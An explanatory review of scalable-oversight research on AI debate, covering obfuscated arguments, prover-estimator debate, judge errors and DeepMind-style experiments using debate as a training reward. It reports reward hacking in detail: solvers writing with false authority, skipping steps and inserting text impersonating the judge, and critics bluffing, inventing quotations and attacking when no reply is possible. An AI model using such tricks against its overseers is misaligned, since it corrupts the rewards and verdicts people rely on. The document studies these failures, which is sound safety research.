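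Williams and colleagues point out that paid labellers can lose the protection of anonymity if they talk to the model themselves, because it can use their messages to tailor its answers to them. Ana would be wise not to discuss the plan with the planner before she grades it.

### Which mistakes more time would remove

Wen's raters had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read. They would probably have avoided many of their mistakes if they had had time to finish it. The answer key came from small groups of people with no time limit, so by construction such groups can answer these questions correctly. But those people had not read a trained model's argument for the wrong answer, and it is unknown how well they would have done if they had.

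More time also does little to help a judge who can't see the evidence. One of the two reward models for questions was trained on the judgements of people who had no time limit but couldn't read the whole passage. Raters still accepted many more of the wrong answers from the model trained against it. Similarly, the user with the failed booking won't learn that the tool returned an error however long he thinks about the chatbot's message, but he would see it at once in the log.

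The programming mistakes fall somewhere in between. The wrong program that passed all four of a rater's tests failed about 73% of the full set. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from that set only about once in 200 times. The rater's tests must have been easier than most, and probably resembled the two easy tests that had served as the reward. With another hour, the rater could have written 20 more tests of the same kind and become even more confident. Harder tests would have shown that the program was wrong, and a helper who thinks differently from the rater might have suggested some within the original ten minutes.

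Extra time may do least to correct a liking for agreement. Someone who enjoys hearing that he is right could enjoy it for years, and copies of him would too. Time does help when it reveals consequences, as when the traveller reaches the airport without a ticket. OpenAI saw that its update had gone wrong after only a weekend of real use. But such consequences appear only after people have acted on an answer, so the 5,000-year evaluators would have to predict them.

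None of these experiments gave raters a day, let alone years, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the effect of more or less capable evaluators. It would be useful to give the same programs to raters with several hours and a few independent helpers, and count how many wrong programs still pass. Researchers would then have to train a new model on those raters' verdicts and count again. The first count would show how many of the old model's tricks survive careful checking, but only the second would include tricks a model learned by training on the careful raters' verdicts.

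## Debate before a limited judge and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The rater who felt certain that a faulty program was correct had run four tests, and the program had passed them all. A second model with an incentive to find fault might have produced a fifth test that the program failed. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game that creates this incentive. Two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model wins and the other loses, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

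Suppose one model defends the water plan and tells Ana that the boreholes will supply 30 million litres a day. The challenger replies that this figure comes from a test done after a wet winter. The defender claims that the engineers corrected it for rainfall, and the challenger points to the page where the uncorrected figure appears. Ana can settle the dispute by reading that one page instead of all 300. None of the helpers in the tree thought to ask about the weather, but the challenger can win the debate by raising it.

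A challenger can win by exposing one false statement, however many good points the defender has made. The debate can therefore follow a single line of argument to its end. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say experiments have to establish where this is true.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

They illustrate the method with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the defender says that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has time to test one number but not a thousand. The defender must also say how many primes are below 500. If it gives the correct figure, 95, it is committed to 74 primes in the upper half, where there are only 73. The challenger picks the upper half, and the defender has to split its count again. After ten rounds, one number remains, and the judge can test it and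 see that the defender's count is wrong. For a range of a trillion numbers, the debate would need 40 rounds.

The same method works for a long calculation. The defender states the result at the halfway point, the challenger says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about only one step.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives a general version of this result. The judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can decide only problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If one model supplies evidence, H can also decide problems whose answers come with evidence it can check. If a second model challenges the answer to a question q, the defender wins a two-statement debate if there is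 a statement x such that H(q, x, y) favours the defender for every reply y.

Each further turn extends the range of problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, debate reaches every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limit on its length. Nobody could write out every possible continuation, but two perfect players can show who wins by playing one game, and a novice can count the score.

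The theorem assumes optimal play, so the model with the right answer always finds the winning reply, even if finding it takes an astronomical amount of computation. It also assumes that the judge is right about the last step. A proof can use a judge defined to suit the problem, but human judges have weaknesses that could lead them to get that step wrong.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image and was not updated while the debaters looked for ways to win. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat every possible false digit, but on only 74.4% when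 the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a digit at the start.

Both players could test moves on the judge before choosing one, so the experiment also shows which of the judge's weaknesses a search finds. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in the debates were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest player could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

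### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They selected judges who answered five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful without knowing the subject.

The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague term early on and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the model saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

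The researchers found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 10,000 steps, all of which have to hold, and one is wrong. Both debaters know from a separate calculation that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the challenger picks a step at random for the judge to examine, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, even a judge who never makes a mistake examines a sound step and awards the win to the flawed argument. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half, as with the primes, gives the same odds, because the challenger has to guess which half contains the flaw about 13 times in a row.

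An honest argument with 10,000 sound steps wins every time, so the reward barely distinguishes it from an argument of the same length with one flawed step. The judge would need to check 5,000 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw, and 9,500 for a 95% chance. An argument with redundancy needs much less checking. If its conclusion fails only when at least 1,000 steps are wrong, 30 random checks will expose a failed argument about 96% of the time.

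A dishonest debater can produce such arguments without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose the false conclusion is that the city will have enough water. The debater picks a claim with about even odds of being true, perhaps that the aquifer under the boreholes connects to the river. It asserts this claim, and also that if the claim is true, the city will have enough water. One of these statements must be false, because together they imply a false conclusion, but a challenger that knows no more about the aquifer can't tell which. The debater can then split each statement again in the same way, and after 14 rounds there are 16,384 statements. Barnes and Christiano show that in formal logic exactly one of the resulting statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

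Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. A challenger that could reliably say which claim is false could factor the number. They doubt that this particular trick would work, because the challenger could tell the judge that failing to find a factor proves little when factors are extremely hard to find.

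The physics arguments had no such warning sign. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying. Honest arguments were long too. The researchers began writing out two of them, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. A judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final step to favour the honest side.

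A reader suggested that the challenger could start a debate about whether the whole argument looked suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel from long experience that an approach will make a problem messy, and this feeling may be reliable even if a layperson cannot check it step by step.

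Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity terms, this is a far smaller class of problems than the original theorem covers. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person can split a question into subquestions that none of the helpers can answer.

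### Asking for probabilities

One way to avoid obfuscation is to have the defender write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. For example, a model that wrote a large program would have to provide documentation that answered every plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge, even when the AI's own version is short.

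*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes the challenger's job. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover gives its answer to the original question, and the estimator gives a probability. The prover receives a small initial reward that is larger on average when the two agree.
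2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim a provisional answer, and those answers imply that the current claim is true or false.
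4. The prover gains or loses the gap between that result and the estimator's earlier probability. If the estimator had said 70% and the prover had called this too low, the prover gains 0.3 when the result is "true" and loses 0.7 when it is "false". The estimator's score changes by the opposite amount.
5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process from the second step. Once a claim is simple enough, a person's verdict replaces the random draw. Gaps in later rounds count for more.

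The worthless argument described earlier can be arranged in four levels, with ten subclaims under each claim. The estimator can tell that the conclusion is false but has no information about where the flaw is. It gives each of the first ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, and each subclaim at the next three levels 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. If the prover says that the last figure is too low, the judge nearly always finds the step correct, and the prover gains 0.0001. Once in 10,000 debates the step is wrong, and the prover loses 0.9999. On average it gains nothing. In the earlier version of debate, the challenger lost because it could not find the flaw, whereas here the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities to gain.

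An estimator could give the same probabilities to an honest argument with 10,000 sound steps. The honest prover would then gain only 0.0001 from the judge's verdict each time. A useful reward requires an argument that depends less on each step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this requirement as *stability*. A way of breaking up a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to hold, ρ is 10, because when one subclaim chosen at random is wrong, each has only a 10% chance of being that one, but the conclusion is always wrong. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and 40 of 60 do. Ten of the 40 have to be wrong to remove the majority. If those ten are chosen at random, each favourable study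 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

The proof guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With four levels, that is one in 100,000 when ρ is 10, about one in 1,000 when ρ is 4, and one in 32 when ρ is 2. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this payoff, or a dishonest prover could earn as much by exploiting them. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's size grows with the inverse square of the permitted error and includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims under each claim. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. A trained estimator might be much smaller than this upper limit, but the bounds show why the theory favours shallow, robust arguments.

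If the prover can't find a stable way to argue for a true answer, the protocol rejects the argument. This is the safer mistake, but it could exclude much sound engineering. Ana's water calculation depends on the demand, reservoir and borehole figures all being right. Adding ten estimates of the borehole yield wouldn't help much if they all relied on the same wet-winter test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that existing oversight methods, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence like this.

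The original proof of the theorem used stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision. The corrected theorem still assumes that some prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument, and that the final human judgements are right. It also describes a game in which the estimator responds almost optimally to whatever the prover does, and training has to get the models to play this way.

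### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small Llama models on multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY. Larger language models replaced the human judge and decided whether the final subclaims were true. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning on the debate reward.

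Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Its average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the first, which had 1 billion.

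Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. They say that their assumptions about calibrated estimates, stable arguments and reliable verdicts all broke down, and that scale alone does not explain this. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. The prover in the main experiment trained only once every five rounds for up to 100 rounds, so it had at most about 20 updates.

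Their abstract reports that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. The experiment also didn't measure obfuscation. It shows that small models can fail to learn the game at all, which is a practical problem for the proposal, but not whether capable debaters could hide a flaw.

### When the judge is wrong about the last step

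The discussion so far assumes that the judge gets the short steps right. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, could prevent this. A debate follows one line of argument, so it may pass through a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Their proposed remedies were to train judges, select better ones and take majority votes. Like extra labels, majority votes do little to correct a false belief that most people share.

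*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before a debate, so that it doesn't credit the debate with answers they already knew. People corrected their judgements and the weaker models did not, so experiments that use weak models in place of human judges may understate how much debate can help people. Judges who began with low confidence gained more, which suggests that firmly held false beliefs remain a problem.

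Evaluators' existing knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods help. They found that the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what debate would need if the judge makes systematic mistakes and nobody knows where they are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The challenger may then replace the judge's answers to up to that fraction of questions with any answers it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that survives every such set of replacements. If the judge's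 real mistakes fall within the limit, they can't let a false argument win, because the challenger can correct all of them.

It matters which questions ε refers to. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained for long enough may steer every debate into that 1%, and the judge could then be wrong every time. Irving points out that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters send to the judge. Researchers still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly, and the questions change as the debaters learn.

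The AI researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers are often unavailable. Irving replied that, in some cases, larger teams with more time and expertise could check a sample of questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. This would give them the most protection that still allows useful work, which may be less than they need.

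Another objection in the comments was that the challenger might be too powerful. If ε covers 1% of all the questions people ever face, the few about Ana's boreholes are such a small share that the challenger could replace the answers to all of them, and even a sound argument would lose. The rule therefore needs a set of questions close enough to the debate to be relevant, but not so close that debaters can fill it with the judge's mistakes.

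### Tests without training against the judge

Most experiments with language models have used a much simpler kind of debate. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

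Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about QuALITY passages that the judge could not read. The judge saw only short quotations, chosen by the debaters and checked against the text. Debate beat consultancy, but its advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from retrieving evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, again with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and weak or absent in tasks where the judge could see all the information.

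In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the reason and also made the comparison fairer. A consultant that has to defend an answer it would reject makes consultancy look worse than it is, so in their version a model proposes its own solution and argues for it. In debate, a critic then chooses whether to agree. The judge sees the problem and the proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers can verify the solution with program tests or, for grid puzzles, the known answers.

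They scored the judge with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. They also examined how often the judge's correct verdicts involved its own reasoning instead of a summary of what the debaters said.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
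| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help.

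The gains came largely from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the most important error to remove from a reward. Adding a second consultant to match debate's extra computing did not close the gap on the programming tasks.

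Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. The size of the effect also depends on the judge's prompt, since a simpler one reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. These results support giving a judge one good independent critique, but they are little evidence about the theorem's method of narrowing a dispute over many rounds. The debates were also much less structured than the step-by-step games in the theory. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this less structured kind of debate directly in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

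The critics in these experiments were not rewarded based on the judge's verdict. They mostly erred by approving bad solutions and seldom invented objections to good ones, so a judge risked little by adopting their view. Training a critic to win would reward it for inventing objections whenever the judge tends to believe them.

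## Debate used as a training reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained critics to win debates. They used the outcome of a debate as the reward for a model learning to solve mathematics problems, and measured whether the model learned to exploit the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy, which used debaters that had not been trained to debate.

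### One model in two roles

The planner was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues did not update while they trained the planner. They chose this pairing to imitate developers who use one generation of models to train the next. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems in the validation set. The planner started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

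The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and each had a known final answer. The researchers used these answers to measure the results but not to calculate the reward, since a developer who had the answers wouldn't need a judge.

In the baseline, the planner writes a solution, and the judge decides eight separate times whether the final answer is right. The planner's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the planner acts as both a solver, which writes the solution, and a critic, which argues against it before the judge decides. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards from both roles train the same network. Each role can reason before it writes, but the judge and the other role see only the final text. In a third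 version, a program rewards the planner whenever its final answer matches the correct one, which gives a rough ceiling for what training with a judge could achieve.

Kenton and colleagues count a fall in the judge's agreement with the truth as reward hacking. They measure agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, then

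MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is then 0.61. If the solver gets better at defending wrong answers, so that the judge accepts 21 of them, the MCC falls to 0.25. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.84, even though the solver still gets only 70 solutions right.

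### Training with and without a critic

In the baseline, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to write with authority, skip steps and declare some problems flawed. It also learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, even though the judge had not changed.

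With a critic, the judge's MCC was stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The solver still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the baseline's other tricks. The critic learned to make some useful objections, pointing out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which sometimes won it a vote or two but rarely a majority.

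Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.63% in the baseline, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore gained 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, or 45% of the gap. That percentage is less certain than the order of the three results, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the 77.30% ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 79%, debate would have closed only a third of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

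The two extra points probably matter less than the steadiness. The researchers could find each run's peak only because they had the true answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline, and could easily train it past its peak.

The solver changed more slowly in debate training, which complicates comparing how long the two versions lasted. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training delays the discovery of exploits as well as of mathematics. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long a slowed-down baseline would have lasted. But slowness alone doesn't explain the higher peak. When the researchers matched solvers and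 critics from slightly different stages of training, neither side showed consistent improvement after about 40% of the run. Debate training seems to have settled down by then, which would be surprising if it were simply on its way to the same collapse.

Another finding helps explain why models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. A model trained on true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while models trained on the judge's verdicts earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on old ones. Cutting the training data to a fifth made this contrast larger. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, whereas a weakness in the judge may be the same across problems. If so, a model that finds the weakness on a few problems can exploit it on all the rest.

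### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers next weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and also letting the solver reply to the critic before the verdict helped more. With this reply, accuracy was nearly as high as it had been when the ordinary judge saw a solution and a critique.

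The ordinary judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because its performance had already held up without one. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals hardly changed a judge's verdicts, but they left open whether rebuttals are useful during training, and the results with the weakened judge suggest that they can be.

The debates before the weakened judge were poor, however. The critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. These bluffs often succeeded with a judge that had no time to work through the mathematics. Most of the critic's valid objections concerned simple copying mistakes. When the solver was allowed to reply, it too used emphatic and accusing language, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details. Kenton and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence for longer debates, although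 neither player behaved as they had hoped.

The researchers also told some players to misbehave. One solver was told to give a wrong final answer, and at first it did, with unexplained leaps in its reasoning. Training brought its accuracy back to roughly the normal peak, both with and without a critic. After that, the baseline again began to exploit the ordinary judge, while debate held up better. In a test with the weakened judge, the critic was also told to mislead the judge. It invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with a normal critic.

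These tests show that a reward can override an instruction, but not that it can override a goal. Solving the problem was an easier way to win than obeying the prompt. A model that had learned in earlier training to try to mislead people might be harder to correct, and the researchers call their test relatively mild. The reward also overrode instructions that the researchers wanted the critic to follow. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

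### Keeping the critic from winning everything

In all the main debate runs, the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward for exceeding it. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. A shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

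Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models and rules will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The order of play favours the critic, because it can read the solution and tailor its attack, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack the critic chooses.

A word limit may suppress good criticism along with bluster, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain, particularly to a judge that couldn't have solved the problem. Developers also have to choose the limit. The researchers could see how each choice affected accuracy because they had the true answers. A developer without true answers would still notice a critic that won nearly every debate, but might not notice that a tight limit was letting subtle errors through. However, the results were not very sensitive to the exact limit.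 The runs with different limits had similar peaks, and accuracy stayed stable at 150 words even though the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

Other simple changes failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the solver exploited it faster than in the baseline, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. The researchers also required solutions in short numbered steps, hoping these would be easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

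The critic can be trained to assess solutions correctly, but training it to persuade the judge when it is right seems much harder. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used the true answers to train the critic. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Either the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or the judge changed them too rarely. This matters for the hope that a capable critic can make a weaker judge more accurate, because much of this critic's ability did not carry over to the judge's verdicts.

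Part of the trouble may be that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that accepts the critic's objection to a step still has to work out the answer for itself. A debate about whether each step is valid would be easier to judge and closer to the original proposal.

Bluffing also earns the critic less reward when something more reliable than the judge checks its claim. In one design, the critic names a single test and predicts that the answer will fail it. An outside validator runs the test, and the critic earns the reward only if the answer fails. For a computer program, the test can be an input with a known correct output. A critic of Ana's water plan could rarely offer a claim that is so easy to check.

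### A dishonest critic and an honest solver

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a critic that lies may still serve its purpose. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty would not directly affect users. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They concede that their critic fell short of this ideal. It pointed out real mistakes, but also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

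The argument is sound as long as the critic's attacks lower the acceptance rate of wrong solutions more than that of right ones. In the earlier example, after the solver had learned to defend wrong answers, the judge accepted 63 of 70 right solutions (90%) and 21 of 30 wrong ones (70%), so being right raised the chance of acceptance by only 20 percentage points. Suppose a harsh critic cuts these numbers to 35 right solutions (50%) and 3 wrong ones (10%). The judge's verdict is then correct in 62 cases instead of 72, because it rejects half of the right solutions. But being right now raises the chance of acceptance by 40 points, so the solver gains twice as much from it. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the solver gains nothing from being right.

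Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project in which accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion, and the problems came from a standard competition mathematics dataset. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on true answers. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts got much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solver and then attacked in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

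The improvement in accuracy suggests that the verdicts still favoured correct solutions on average. But the published learning curves come from one random seed, and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

Several differences could explain why the judge remained reliable in one project and not in the other. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens so that training could still improve it. With so few tokens to reason in, a solver may struggle to write a solution that withstands criticism, and a critic may find it easier to bluster than to find a real mistake. In the DeepMind experiment, the problems were harder and the planner could still get much better at both solving and criticising.

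The critic in the concurrent project could write up to 768 tokens, or about 570 words at the usual ratio, nearly four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues permitted. It also always spoke last. The project's team suggested penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their closing statements at the same time.

The strength of the judge probably matters too. DeepMind's weakened judge was also fooled by bluffs, so with that judge the two projects' results look much more alike. When the other team replaced the Llama judge with the Qwen model itself, the critic's exploitation developed more slowly. But this judge was nearly perfect at the start, so no form of debate could improve much on the baseline.

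Finally, the concurrent project measured how often the judge was right, while Kenton and colleagues used the MCC. In the example of the harsh critic, the share of correct verdicts falls from 72% to 62%, but the MCC rises from 0.25 to 0.38, so whether the critic seems to help the judge depends on the measure. The published results don't show how much of the disagreement between the projects comes from the difference in measures.

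### Does the critic have to learn?

Freezing the critic during training would save compute and prevent it from learning to exploit the judge, but a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form another fixed grader. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. In preliminary runs, training with a frozen critic went no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

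The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 by selecting answers instead of training a model. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The longest version added 20 rebuttals to each critique, bringing the total to more than 50,000 model calls and the cost to about $500 per question. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution in each combination was correct.

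The researchers could use these scores to calculate what happens when each side picks its best of n attempts. If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best by score, the one in position k wins a best-of-n draw with probability (k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n. With 50 solutions and n = 20, the top-scoring one wins about 33% of the time. The critic's choice is calculated the same way, except that the critic picks the critique that lowers the solution's score the most.

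On ten programming questions, moving from a single attempt to the best of 20 raised the judge's approval but lowered the solver's accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Letting the critic pick its most damaging critique instead of taking an ordinary one made no significant difference on the programming questions, visual puzzles or formal proofs. On the puzzles, however, picking the best of 20 raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and on the proofs a rebuttal reduced accuracy.

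A stronger critic helped on some questions but not others. In one case, the judge gave a wrong program a 59% chance of being correct after reading a weak critique that hadn't found an input on which the program broke. When a stronger critique found such an input, the judge's estimate fell to zero. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample, and choosing the most damaging critique made accuracy worse. Selecting more strongly among critiques seems to have favoured the truth when the critic could find proof, but otherwise to have favoured rhetoric. A follow-up in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques usually helped more than picking the harshest one.

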